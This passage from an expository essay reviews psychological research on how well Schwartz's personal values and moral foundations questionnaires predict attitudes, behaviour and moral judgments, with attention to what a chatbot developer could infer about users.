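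When one value promotes an act and another inhibits it, the two scores together should predict the act better than either alone, but the gain is small if the values are strongly negatively correlated. For example, if the promoting value correlates with the act at 0.2 and the inhibiting value at −0.2, each accounts for 4% of the variance. If the two values are unrelated, the difference between a person's two scores correlates with the act at 0.28 and accounts for 8%. But values on opposite sides of the circle tend to be negatively correlated, at least after centring. People who prize success, for instance, tend to give less weight to others' interests. If the correlation between the two values is −0.5, the second score adds little, because the difference between the scores correlates with the act at only 0.23 and accounts for 5%.

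### Broad attitudes

The widest survey of the evidence on attitudes is a 2013 meta-analysis by Boer and Fischer, which pooled 91 sets of results. According to the summary in Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, attitudes concerned with care and fairness, including environmental ones, depend on how far a person favours self-transcendence over self-enhancement. Political and religious attitudes, which involve authority and purity, depend on how far a person favours conservation over openness to change. Attitudes towards one's own group are less predictable because the values behind them vary with the national context.

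The size of such links is well documented for misconduct, for example. Some earlier studies found that people who value achievement are more willing to behave unethically, and others found the opposite, but only 5 of the 17 studies that Feldman and colleagues reviewed used Schwartz's theory. They therefore ran their own meta-analysis of 12 samples with 105,928 people. In most of the smaller samples, participants said how acceptable they found 26 business practices, such as claiming credit for a colleague's work. The two big international surveys asked only three or four questions each, about things like buying stolen goods, dodging fares and cheating on taxes.

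Tolerance of misconduct correlated at 0.31 with self-enhancement, 0.20 with openness to change, −0.25 with self-transcendence and −0.26 with conservation. The strongest correlation accounts for about 10% of the variance. We cannot add up the variance for all four values, because their scores overlap. Feldman and colleagues corrected the correlations for measurement error, so the figures overstate how well the questionnaires themselves predict. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, the uncorrected correlation for self-enhancement would be about 0.22, or 5% of the variance.

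The correlations fit the circle well, rising and falling around it in a single wave. Boer and Fischer devised an index of how closely a set of correlations follows a given wave, on which 0.4 means weak agreement, 0.6 moderate and 0.8 strong. Feldman and colleagues had predicted a wave that peaks at self-enhancement and is lowest at self-transcendence and conservation, and it scored 0.88. This is good evidence that the theory correctly orders the values by how they relate to misconduct, but it doesn't show that the relationships are strong, since correlations can follow a wave perfectly and all be small.

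Boer and Fischer found that cultural context changes the links between values and attitudes, whereas Feldman and colleagues looked for cultural differences and found none. But Feldman and colleagues had only 12 samples to compare, and two of them, which together supplied 97% of the participants, pooled people from many countries, so their meta-analysis could easily have missed differences between nations. Weights that a developer estimates in one country may not work in another.

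### Opinions on sex, death and foreigners

Questions about euthanasia or adultery are closer to what people argue about or might ask a chatbot. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, asked 762 members of a German online panel such questions and gave them Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. The participants' average age was 37, and 54% had the highest German school qualification.

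Beckers and colleagues first predicted each attitude from age, gender, education, religiosity and political position. The models for xenophobia and end-of-life issues also included how deprived people felt, and the xenophobia model included how much contact they had with foreigners. They then added scores for conservation, openness to change and self-transcendence. They left out self-enhancement because it was too strongly correlated with the other three for the model to separate its effect. The table shows how much variance the models explained in each attitude.

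| Attitude | Background variables only | With three value scores added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 31.3% | 58.4% | 27.1 |
| Sexual permissiveness (casual sex, prostitution) | 19.7% | 34.7% | 15.0 |
| Non-traditional sexuality (premarital sex, homosexuality) | 19.7% | 31.4% | 11.7 |
| Unfaithfulness to a partner | 8.3% | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| End-of-life issues (euthanasia, assisted suicide, living wills) | 22.1% | 25.0% | 2.9 |

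Some of these gains are impressive, especially given that the model already accounted for people's religion and politics. But Beckers and colleagues used structural equation models, which correct for measurement error in both the values and the attitudes, and this makes the gains larger than they would be with uncorrected scores.

The gains may also be too low. Religiosity and political position partly express a person's values, so the background variables account for some variation that value scores could have predicted alone. This matters most for end-of-life issues. Religiosity was the strongest predictor of those attitudes and was highly correlated with conservation, so conservation may have had little left to add. If a developer already knows that a user is devout, a values questionnaire would add almost nothing to a prediction of the user's views on euthanasia, but it might add more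 if the developer knows nothing about the user.

The pattern only partly matches Boer and Fischer's map. Conservation lowered acceptance of casual sex and openness raised it by about the same amount, as expected for a matter of purity. But self-transcendence had the largest effect on acceptance of non-traditional sexuality. Many respondents may have treated the questions about homosexuality as more about tolerance of other people than about purity. Xenophobia rose with conservation and fell with self-transcendence.

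Contrary to the prediction, people who scored higher on openness to change were more xenophobic when the other values were held constant. When predictors are this strongly correlated, a regression may estimate their combined contribution quite well but give misleading weights to the individual values. An AI system that infers that a user welcomes immigrants because the user is open to change would be relying on the kind of link that changed sign here.

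Beckers and colleagues also tested two alternatives to Schwartz's values. Ronald Inglehart's postmaterialism, a measure of whether people put freedom and self-expression ahead of economic and physical security, added four points for xenophobia and no more than one for anything else. Christian Welzel's self-expression scale did better than Schwartz's values on end-of-life issues, with a total of 29.1%. The scale includes questions about whether abortion, divorce and homosexuality can ever be justified, so it predicts moral opinions partly from other moral opinions.

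### Helping, well-being and the environment

In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) gave seven value questionnaires to psychology students at Cardiff University and got complete data from 236 of them, 212 of whom were women. The students also reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity, and 12 environmentally friendly things, such as turning off unused lights. They also answered 12 questions about their recent mental health.

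All nineteen Schwartz values together explained 14% of the variance in helping, 16% in mental health and 23% in environmental behaviour. These figures are adjusted because nineteen predictors would explain about 8% of the variance in a sample of 236 students by chance. They estimate how much variance the best possible weights would explain. The weights estimated from these students would explain less in new students. Standard formulas give both the unadjusted R² and the R² expected in new students.

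| Outcome | R² before adjustment | Adjusted R² | Expected R² for new students | Most strongly correlated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 21% | 14% | 7% | Universalism–nature, 0.29 |
| Mental health | 23% | 16% | 9% | Face, 0.27 |
| Environmental behaviour | 29% | 23% | 16% | Universalism–nature, 0.48 |

The rival instruments were weaker predictors than the Schwartz values. The Basic Value Survey, in which people rate eighteen values that form six scores, explained 6% of the variance in helping, 3% in mental health and 8% in environmental behaviour, and it added nothing significant once the Schwartz values were in the model. The Social Value Orientation scale, in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger, explained none of the variance in helping or mental health and 2% in environmental behaviour. Hanel and colleagues had expected it to be the best predictor of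 helping, since sharing points is itself a way of helping.

Hanel and colleagues left four questionnaires out of the comparison. Three had items that people answered too inconsistently. No scale in Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module had an alpha above 0.29, which is unsurprising because the module was designed to compare countries, not individual students. The highest alpha for the Study of Values, a mid-twentieth-century instrument, was 0.26, and the two halves of Inglehart's scale correlated at only 0.36. The fourth, the Rokeach Value Survey, was dropped because its scores were too closely related to each other for a regression to separate them. The Schwartz questionnaire also had an advantage unrelated to theory over the other two questionnaires that remained, because it has 57 items and they have 18 and 9.

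The individual correlations raise a doubt about what the Schwartz scores were measuring. According to Schwartz's circle, a behaviour that correlates positively with universalism should be less common among people who value power. But 17 of the 19 values correlated positively with helping, including power–dominance at 0.16. Hanel and colleagues suggest that helping can also win status, noting that power–dominance correlated at 0.25 with having helped a stranger push a car. The pattern may also reflect how students used the rating scales. The scores were uncentred, so students who tend to choose high numbers would have scored high on most values and most kinds of helping, which may account for some of the 14%.

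The result for mental health is hard to interpret for another reason. Students who valued face, meaning their public image, scored higher on the mental health scale, and Hanel and colleagues describe high scores as meaning poor well-being. These students therefore reported more problems than others did, yet Hanel and colleagues suggest that such people may hide their problems.

### How much of the prediction is overlap of content

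Universalism–nature had a correlation of 0.48 with environmental behaviour, by far the strongest in the study, and alone explained 23% of the variance. All nineteen values together explained the same share after adjustment for the number of predictors. Adding the other eighteen values raised the unadjusted R² by about six points, which is what eighteen random variables would be expected to add. In new students, universalism–nature alone should explain about 22% of the variance, compared with 16% for all nineteen values.

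One of the items for this value is "It is important to her to care for nature", so a sceptic could say that the questionnaire and the behaviour scale both measure whether students are environmentalists. Hanel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the Schwartz questionnaire may have predicted the outcomes better than the Basic Value Survey partly because its items describe people in terms closer to behaviour, and so are closer in meaning to the outcomes.

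A value measure overlaps most with the outcome it predicts when both include the same question. Beckers and colleagues avoided this by not using Welzel's scale to predict attitudes to non-traditional sexuality, since both included a question on homosexuality. They also repeated their analysis of end-of-life issues without the scale's abortion item, in case views on abortion were standing in for views on the end of life, and the results hardly changed. Valuing nature and turning off the lights overlap less. A student may turn off the lights to save money or cycle because she has no car, and somebody who loves nature may drive because there is no bus. The correlation between valuing nature and such behaviour is informative because these other influences could have made it low, but it was not.

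Defenders can make two further replies. According to Beckers and colleagues, the main strength of Schwartz's items is that they refer to no particular situation and so overlap less with other measures than postmaterialism and self-expression do. Defenders can also argue that overlap with one value cannot explain the wave of correlations around the whole circle, but overlap could also produce such a wave. If an outcome overlaps with universalism–nature, it will also correlate with whatever correlates with universalism–nature, and those correlations will fade with distance around the circle. In the Cardiff data, the other two universalism values each correlated with environmental behaviour at 0.22, which is roughly what we would expect if they had no influence of their own.

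Overlap between the value items and the judgments being predicted does no harm if prediction is the only goal. If a user has said that nature matters to her, a system can reasonably predict that she will care about the environmental costs of a flight. But fifty-seven general statements cannot closely resemble every question people bring to a chatbot. The strong result for the environment is therefore a poor guide to how well the scores would predict judgments on subjects that no item resembles, such as a friend's broken promise.

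### From scales to single acts

Each outcome in the Cardiff study is an average of at least twelve answers, and such averages are easier to predict than single answers, as the previous section explained. Universalism–nature correlates at 0.48 with the environmental scale, whose twelve items have an alpha of 0.69. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.23 with a typical item, so universalism–nature accounts for about 5% of the variance in how often a student does a typical one of these things. The same calculation for helping reduces a correlation of 0.29 to about 0.14, or 2% of the variance. Hanel and colleagues report that universalism–nature correlated at most 0.15 with pushing a stranger's car and at most 0.12 with helping an acquaintance move house.

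Even those items concern habits, and the students reported them themselves. People who describe their values and their conduct in the same sitting may flatter themselves or make the two accounts match. Feldman and colleagues instead observed behaviour directly, in 135 Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker earned 10 cents for completing a survey that included the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. At the end, they read that the European Union had funded the research, that its rules entitled EU residents to a 2-cent bonus, and that the researchers could not check where they were. The survey software did record their location, so the researchers could tell that anyone who claimed to live in the EU was lying.

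Cheating correlated at 0.20 with self-enhancement and at −0.20 with conservation, so each accounted for 4% of the variance. With only 135 people, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.36 in size. Self-transcendence was not significantly related to cheating, as the trade-off account predicts for a lie with no identifiable victim. Openness to change was again an inconsistent predictor, associated with greater tolerance of misconduct in the meta-analysis but with less cheating in a regression on this experiment's data.

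Feldman and colleagues note that the correlations were weaker than those for attitudes, and attribute this to the difficulty of predicting one narrow act from a broad concept. But they corrected only the attitude correlations for measurement error. Without that correction, the attitude correlation for self-enhancement might be about 0.22, as calculated above, which is close to 0.20. The experiment is too small to show whether values predict a single act of cheating less well than opinions about cheating.

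Their third study used the Facebook posts of 1,024 people, who had written an average of about 4,600 words each. A formula from earlier research rated how dishonest each person's language looked, based on signs such as few uses of "I" and many negative emotion words. No correlation between these ratings and values exceeded 0.10, and self-enhancement explained about 1% of the variance beyond age and gender. These results are weak evidence about honesty because the formula, at its best, distinguished lies from truth 67% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Even a strong link between values and lying would therefore have looked weak.

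In the Cardiff data, students also divided points between themselves and a stranger, a task that recorded their choices rather than their descriptions of themselves. Those who consistently split the points evenly scored higher on universalism–concern (a correlation of 0.24) and lower on achievement and power–resources (−0.17 for both). These are biserial correlations, which run higher than ordinary ones. Values therefore still correlate with behaviour when people do not report on it themselves, but the observed correlations are around 0.2, well below the 0.48 between two questionnaires about the environment.

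To get closer to ordinary behaviour, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, collected reports on 13,873 acts in daily life from 374 people, about 37 acts each. They distinguish value traits, which guide a person over time and are what a questionnaire measures, from value states, which guide a particular act. Somebody with a low score for security may still be acting on it when checking the locks before a holiday. Ratings of value states can show whether values conflict in practice as the circle implies, but they cannot predict an act in advance, because the person supplies them along with the act. A developer who wants to anticipate a user's judgment has only trait scores to work from.

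Critics also object that too much of this research relies on students. The Cardiff sample consisted entirely of psychology students, 90% of them female, with an average age of 20. The results may not hold for the general population, but they are not necessarily too high, because people of similar age, education and outlook differ less in their values, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers correlations. The more varied German panel yielded larger percentages, though partly because of a different statistical method. The best answer to this objection is the meta-analysis by Feldman and colleagues, in which nearly all participants came from large population surveys.

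### Four values, ten or nineteen

A finer division helps when the outcome depends on one part of a broader value. For example, only the nature part of universalism correlated strongly with the Cardiff students' environmental behaviour. If universalism's three parts correlate with each other at 0.4 to 0.5, a single score that averages them would correlate with the behaviour at a little under 0.4 and account for about 15% of the variance, compared with 23% for the nature score alone. In the German data, Beckers and colleagues had to allow for an extra correlation between the older questionnaire's two items about the environment to make their model fit, and they suggest that the topic may form a separate part of universalism.

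Power is a similar case on a smaller scale. Helping correlated at 0.16 with power–dominance and at 0.01 with power–resources, a difference that a single power score would hide. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which detailed value measures revealed far more about people's stage of life than broad ones did. The result suggests that broad scores discard real differences between people, although it concerns age rather than moral judgment. Personality researchers have gone further and compared broad scales with single questionnaire items.

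Using more value scores also makes each value's effect harder to estimate, because every extra value needs a weight and neighbouring values are very similar. Beckers and colleagues could not separate tradition from conformity, and the combined score correlated with security at 0.81. They could not put all nine remaining values into one model, so they used the higher-order groups instead. In the Cardiff study, the single best value should predict helping in new students about as well as all nineteen values together, explaining 7% of the variance.

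That comparison depends on how many people are available to estimate the weights. With data from 236 students, errors in the nineteen weights would cut the expected R² for helping from 14% to 7%. With data from 10,000 people, the loss would be about 0.2 percentage points. A company with many users could therefore use all nineteen values, and might explain twice as much of the variance in helping as a small study could. For environmental behaviour, it would still get almost all of its predictive power from the three items about nature.

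## How well moral foundations predict moral judgments

The moral foundations cover only right and wrong, so we might expect them to predict moral judgments better than Schwartz's values, which cover every kind of goal. Foundation scores predict fairly well how harshly a person judges a whole class of acts, such as disloyal acts. Together, the five scores explain 17% to 38% of the differences between people, depending on the class. For a single act, the score for the matching foundation probably explains only 3% to 10%. Much of this predictive power comes from one broad contrast, between concern for individuals (care and fairness) and concern for groups and order (loyalty, authority and purity).

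### Opinions and personality

In 2012 Spassena Koleva and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to predict people's positions on American "culture war" issues. According to Atari and colleagues, the scores predicted these positions even after accounting for political ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. This is a demanding test, because we can already guess a lot about someone's view of abortion from their politics and churchgoing. Koleva and colleagues singled out purity as especially helpful. This may be partly because the purity scale overlaps with the issues, since it includes the statement that chastity is a valuable virtue, which is close to an opinion about casual sex.

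Overlap is less of a concern with sacrificial dilemmas. Damien Crone and Simon Laham reported in 2015 that several foundations, not just care, predict people's answers to these dilemmas. However, noise in the answers limits how well the foundations can predict them.

Atari and colleagues compared the older MFQ with their own MFQ-2 on a much wider range of outcomes. They gave both questionnaires to 1,410 people, mostly Americans, in six samples. Each sample also completed other scales, on subjects such as empathy, psychopathy, religiosity, disgust and support for redistribution. Across 30 outcome scores, the older questionnaire explained 30% of the variance on average and the MFQ-2 explained 37%. Adding the MFQ-2 to the older questionnaire increased the variance explained by an average of 13.7 percentage points across 18 measures.

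These percentages are higher than most for Schwartz's values, but none of the outcomes is a judgment of a concrete case, and several closely resemble the scores that predict them. The MFQ-2 equality scale includes the statement that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, so its correlation of 0.56 with support for redistribution is unsurprising. Similarly, loyalty scores correlate at 0.78 with a scale of group loyalty. Purity and disgust sensitivity are less similar in content, and their correlation is 0.40, or 16% of the variance.

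Some of the correlations may reflect a habit of agreeing with statements. People with high equality scores tended to favour distributing rewards by merit (0.42), almost as strongly as people with high proportionality scores did (0.50), yet equality and proportionality scores were unrelated across the whole study (0.02). People who agree with most statements would score high on both equality and support for merit-based rewards, whatever their view of fairness.

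### From the questionnaire to concrete acts

*Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) provides a more direct test. Each of its 132 vignettes uses 14 to 17 words to describe an act, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Sixteen of the acts break only a convention, like drinking a whole cup of coffee with a spoon, and serve as a comparison. About 30 people rated each vignette and chose the main reason the act was wrong. Clifford and colleagues kept a moral vignette only if at least 60% of raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation.

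In a second study, 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated all the vignettes and completed the MFQ. Clifford and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of acts that the same people tend to judge harshly. The groups largely matched the foundations, except that care split into emotional harm and physical harm (mostly to animals). The table shows how well the MFQ predicted people's scores on these groups.

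| Class of acts | Correlation with the matching MFQ score | Variance explained by that score alone | Variance explained by all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 0.50 | 25% | 30% |
| Physical harm | 0.51 | 26% | 30% |
| Cheating | 0.40 | 16% | 17% |
| Disloyalty | 0.56 | 31% | 34% |
| Disrespect for authority | 0.51 | 26% | 33% |
| Impurity | 0.58 | 34% | 38% |

The five scores also explained 20% of the variance in judgments of a seventh group of vignettes, which were about coercion within families and belong to a proposed sixth foundation, liberty. Five random predictors would explain only about 1% in a sample of this size, so chance is not a serious problem. A bigger concern is that people answered the questionnaire and judged the vignettes in the same session, as in some of the studies of Schwartz's values.

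Each percentage in the table applies to a class of acts. We can estimate the figure for a single vignette from its factor loading, which measures how closely ratings of that vignette follow the class. The loadings average about 0.57 for disloyalty, 0.48 for impurity and 0.45 for cheating. Multiplying them by the correlations in the table gives correlations of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.18, so the matching score should explain about 10%, 8% and 3% of the variance in ratings of a typical vignette. These estimates may be somewhat low because they ignore the overlap between classes. Even so, two of the three are higher than the 2% to 5% that Schwartz's values typically explain for single acts.

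Questionnaires that ask about concrete acts do not necessarily predict moral judgments better. The Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale asks people how willing they would be to do bad things for money, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Their answers explained only 3% to 15% of the variance in their judgments of the same classes of acts. People's willingness to do such things for money seems to be distinct from how they judge others.

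### Comparing acts in pairs

The best-known claim about the foundations is that liberals and conservatives weigh them differently. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, reported four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Most later evidence for this difference comes from the MFQ. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations*, argue that the questionnaire exaggerates the difference.

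Their first objection is based on the theory itself, which holds that moral judgments come from fast intuitions whose causes people cannot observe. If so, people can't reliably report which considerations matter to them, and may give whatever answer fits their politics. The items are also vague. When asked about "a lack of respect for authority", one respondent may imagine a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier refusing an order. Finally, people rate the items one at a time, so they never have to choose between foundations.

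Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore had people compare concrete acts. The polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States six pairs each, drawn at random from 74 of Clifford and colleagues' vignettes. In one pair, a man lied about his days off and another man left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Respondents chose the act that was more wrong or said that the two were about the same. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of MFQ items in the same way. Half chose the statement they agreed with more, and the other half chose the consideration more relevant to their moral thinking.

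To turn the choices into a scale, Blumenau and Lauderdale used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every act a severity number. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the model works as follows:

log odds that people call act A worse than act B = severity of A − severity of B

If acts A and B are equally severe, people are equally likely to choose either. If A is one point more severe, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of people should choose A. With a gap of two points, 88% should. The researchers estimate the severities that best fit all the choices together, much as chess federations estimate players' strength from their results. Because every answer is a comparison, a respondent's general harshness or leniency (the person effect) does not affect the estimated severities.

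The model also treats each act's severity as the average for its foundation plus a deviation specific to that act. The foundation averages explained 38% of the variation in severity between vignettes in Britain and 31% in the United States. These percentages describe how severe different acts seem to the average respondent and don't measure how well a person's foundation scores predict that person's judgments. A foundation label is a crude guide to severity, since about two thirds of the variation is between acts that violate the same foundation.

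Blumenau and Lauderdale then estimated separate severities for people of different political views. The table shows how strongly the severities correlated between opposing groups.

| Groups compared | Vignettes, Britain | Vignettes, United States | MFQ items, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Left and right ranked the concrete acts almost identically but disagreed about the abstract items. The correlations for MFQ items are imprecise, because there are only 30 items. The 95% interval for the 0.37 runs from −0.02 to 0.68, which is still well below the range for the American vignettes (0.85 to 0.95). The figure for the British extremes is uncertain too, as only 4.5% of British respondents placed themselves there. Voting gave the same picture as ideology, with a correlation of 0.95 between Trump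 and Biden voters and 0.98 between supporters and opponents of Brexit. (Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in a preprint of the same study, give slightly different figures, including 0.35 for left and right on the MFQ items.)

People on the right still put more weight on loyalty, by about as much as in the questionnaire experiment. Political differences over care and authority were smaller, and there was no consistent difference over fairness or purity. But conservatives considered the disloyal acts much less serious, on average, than the cruel or unfair ones.

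Both sides also judged the impure acts about as severely as the cruel and unfair ones, although purity ranks low when people compare abstract items. Blumenau and Lauderdale acknowledge that Clifford and colleagues may have written more extreme examples for purity than for loyalty. Nobody has a list of all possible violations to sample fairly from, so the average severity of a foundation's violations always depends partly on who wrote the examples.

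Other research suggests that some political differences in the scores come from what people imagine when they read the items. In a 2014 study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, liberals were more likely than conservatives to endorse obedience when the authorities were liberal. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* similarly argues that conservatives may seem to care more about purity when the topic is chastity, but that liberals can see impurity in vaccines and pollution.

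### Why political groups can agree when individuals do not

Blumenau and Lauderdale compared the averages of political groups, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Their correlations therefore don't show that people agree about moral cases, or that foundation scores are useless. In the hypothetical study from an earlier section, cases accounted for 45% of the variance, stable person-by-case differences for 20% and noise for 25%. Any two people's ratings would correlate at only 0.5 across the cases, but if the differences between them had nothing to do with politics, the averages of two political groups of 1,000 people each would still correlate at more than 0.99.

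The vignette experiment also did not use anyone's MFQ scores, and six comparisons per person are too few to estimate an individual's weights. Clifford and colleagues had both MFQ scores and moral judgments from the same people, and their results help reconcile the two studies. Conservatism correlated at 0.22 with loyalty scores, and loyalty scores correlated at 0.56 with judgments of disloyal acts. If ideology were related to those judgments only through the loyalty score, we would expect a correlation of 0.22 × 0.56 ≈ 0.12, which is what they found. For authority, the expected correlation is 0.10 and the observed one is 0.11. Political differences over concrete acts can therefore be small even when individual scores predict judgments reasonably well.

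The calculation works less well for the other foundations. Conservatism correlated at 0.23 with judgments of impure acts, about twice the expected figure, and was unrelated to judgments of cheating, where the expected correlation was −0.10. The purity result also conflicts with that of Blumenau and Lauderdale, who found no political difference there. They attribute such discrepancies mainly to their larger, nationally representative samples and to their use of comparisons instead of ratings.

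Another limitation is that Clifford and colleagues deliberately avoided political content when they wrote the vignettes. Blumenau and Lauderdale defend this choice in their preprint, arguing that if they had included abortion, they would probably have found a large gap between left and right but could not have told whether it came from moral intuitions or from people adopting their party's position. That is a good reason to leave political acts out of a test of the theory, but it doesn't apply to a developer who wants to predict a user's opinions. People ask chatbots about abortion, and the prediction is useful whatever the opinion's origin. The high correlations between left and right can't be assumed to hold for political questions.

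### How many dimensions the scores contain

Correlations among the five MFQ scores suggest that the questionnaire mainly measures two broad concerns, the individualizing (care and fairness) and the binding (loyalty, authority and purity). In Clifford and colleagues' data, care and fairness correlated at 0.65, and the three binding scores correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.70. Correlations between the two sets were much lower, from 0.32 to 0.41.

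To see what this means for prediction, we can compare two foundations at a time, such as purity and care (here, concern about physical harm). If the scores predict judgments, people whose purity scores are higher relative to their care scores should also judge impure acts more harshly relative to physically harmful ones. Clifford and colleagues report the correlations needed to calculate what share of the variation in this relative harshness the difference between the two scores explains.

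| Foundations compared | Variance explained in relative harshness |
|---|---|
| Care and purity | 28% |
| Care and loyalty | 26% |
| Care and authority | 24% |
| Fairness and purity | 15% |
| Fairness and loyalty | 13% |
| Fairness and authority | 10% |
| Loyalty and purity | 7% |
| Care and fairness | 4% |
| Authority and purity | 2% |
| Loyalty and authority | 2% |

The scores are informative in the first six rows, which compare an individualizing foundation with a binding one. (The figure for care and purity falls to 14% when emotional harm replaces physical harm.) They are nearly useless for comparing two foundations within either group. For example, a user's loyalty and authority scores barely help a system predict whether that user will judge a disloyal employee more harshly than a disobedient one. These percentages are for whole classes of acts and would be lower for a single pair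 of acts.

Part of the problem is measurement. When two scores are strongly correlated, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share but leaves the measurement error. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33. People may really differ in whether they put loyalty or authority first, but the questionnaire measures that difference too poorly to be of much use.

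Researchers disagree about what structure would fit better. Clifford and colleagues' analysis of the vignettes supports separate foundations, since disloyal and disobedient acts formed distinct groups even though questionnaire scores for loyalty and authority are hard to tell apart. In a 2021 reanalysis of the MFQ, Zakharin and Bates split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity. This gave seven factors, with broader individualizing and binding factors above them. Kurt Gray and colleagues instead argue that all moral judgment is about harm.

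### Comparing scores across countries

The structure also varies between countries. Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-2 to 3,902 people in 19 countries and used a network method to see which foundations cluster. In 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland, New Zealand and Peru each had two clusters, and in Peru equality clustered with purity. The division into individualizing and binding foundations is clear in American data but may therefore be of little use for describing people elsewhere.

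Before comparing scores between countries, researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a concern give the same answers wherever they live. One study of a short version of the older MFQ in 27 countries found that it lacked the necessary invariance, while another found the MFQ's five-factor structure stable across Western and non-Western societies. Studies in Iran, Britain and Pakistan failed to confirm the original structure.

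The MFQ-2 is more consistent across countries. Atari and colleagues accepted a scale if no more than 25% of its item parameters differed between countries. Five of the six foundations passed, although loyalty only just did, at 24.6%. Purity failed, with 39.5% of one type of parameter differing. Egyptians averaged 4.19 out of 5 for purity and the Irish 2.51, but part of that gap may come from how people in each country understand the items. An item comparing the body to a temple was the least consistent. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing users only with others from the same country and estimating separate weights for each country.

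### Whether the scores last, and what they cause

Foundation scores are not very stable, so a stored score may not stay accurate enough to be useful. Kevin Smith and colleagues argued in 2017 that individuals' moral attitudes change too much over time to be the stable dispositions that shape political views. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith reported in 2019 that changes in people's ideology predict changes in their moral attitudes, but not the reverse. In an experiment by David Ciuk, political framing also affected how strongly people endorsed the foundations.

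The theory's defenders have an answer to the first point. Graham, Haidt and their co-authors wrote in 2013 that the foundations are innate only in the sense that the mind has some organisation before experience, which upbringing and culture then build on. On this view, a person's scores can change without contradicting the theory. But the more experience can change the scores, the less plausible it is that they explain a person's politics.

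Defenders can also blame measurement error in the questionnaire. In one of Atari and colleagues' samples, the older MFQ had alphas of 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness. With reliabilities like these, even a concern that never changed would have a retest correlation of only about 0.65. Measurement error can also distort tests of causal direction. If researchers measure ideology more precisely than moral concerns, ideology may look like the cause for that reason alone, unless the analysis corrects for the difference.

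The causal dispute matters less for prediction, which requires only that scores and judgments be correlated. Hatemi and colleagues themselves accept that morality and ideology are related. In Clifford and colleagues' data, ideology shared at most 6% of its variance with any MFQ score. The scores therefore contain more than ideology, and a developer could not replace the questionnaire with one question about politics. The scores' instability is a more practical concern, since a developer would have to ask users to repeat the questionnaire from time to time.

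### Adding foundations to Schwartz's values

A developer might also collect both foundation scores and Schwartz values. The second set adds less where the two overlap more, and the overlap varies greatly by foundation. Atari and colleagues correlated MFQ-2 scores with groups of items from the Schwartz Value Survey. Authority correlated at 0.76 with items about tradition, obedience and social order, and purity at 0.72 with items about cleanliness, devoutness and self-discipline. Care correlated at 0.50 with benevolence, and proportionality at only 0.22 with success. The researchers chose these items to match the foundations, so a full set of value scores might correspond to them less closely.

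Suppose a value score and a foundation score each correlate at 0.3 with some judgment, so each alone explains 9% of the variance. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.76, together they explain 10%, and the second questionnaire is hardly worth a user's time. If they correlate at 0.50, they explain 12%, and at 0.22, almost 15%. So foundation scores should add least for users whose value scores already show how much they care about tradition and obedience, and most on questions about proportional reward, which Schwartz's list does not cover directly.

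## Why people with the same values judge the same case differently

Two people with identical value scores can reach opposite verdicts on the same case because a verdict depends on steps that the scores do not record. A person has to see that a value applies, decide which side it favours, form beliefs about the facts, weigh the value against others and take account of who is involved. The weighted-sum formula leaves most of this out, so in every case it predicts the same verdict for both people.

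Assisted dying is a good example because value scores predict views on it poorly. In the German panel that Beckers and colleagues studied, religion, politics and values together explained only a quarter of the differences in attitudes to end-of-life issues. Suppose that two people, Clara and David, both score +1.4 for benevolence–caring and +1.0 for self-direction–action, and that no other value is relevant to the case. An 81-year-old man with terminal cancer asks his doctor for a lethal drug, and the doctor legally prescribes it. If both values favour the prescription, each has a relevance of −1 to its wrongness. Clara's and David's weighted scores then each sum to −2.4, which predicts that both will approve, but only Clara does.

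### Seeing that a value applies

David may not think of self-direction. He sees a sick man and a doctor, thinks of care, and never asks whose decision it is. His sum is then −1.4, so he should still approve of the doctor, but less firmly than Clara.

In psychology, a value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that a person counts as an example of an abstract value. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues collected such examples from 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and Wales. Each participant received four of 23 values, such as equality or loyalty, and listed typical situations in which each value mattered, including who was involved and what they did. Between 23 and 44 people in each country answered for each value. The researchers counted recurring words, then reread the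 answers to see what people had meant.

Earlier surveys found that nationality accounts for only 2% to 12% of the differences in how important people consider a value. The researchers expected the examples people gave of each value to vary more between countries, and some did. Among the Brazilians, 62% mentioned throwing rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of the Indians. Among the British, 57% mentioned art as an example of creativity, compared with 6% of the Indians. These were the only two gaps of at least 50 percentage points. Smaller gaps often reflected local conditions. For example, some Brazilians associated family security with electric fences, and some Indians associated equality with caste.

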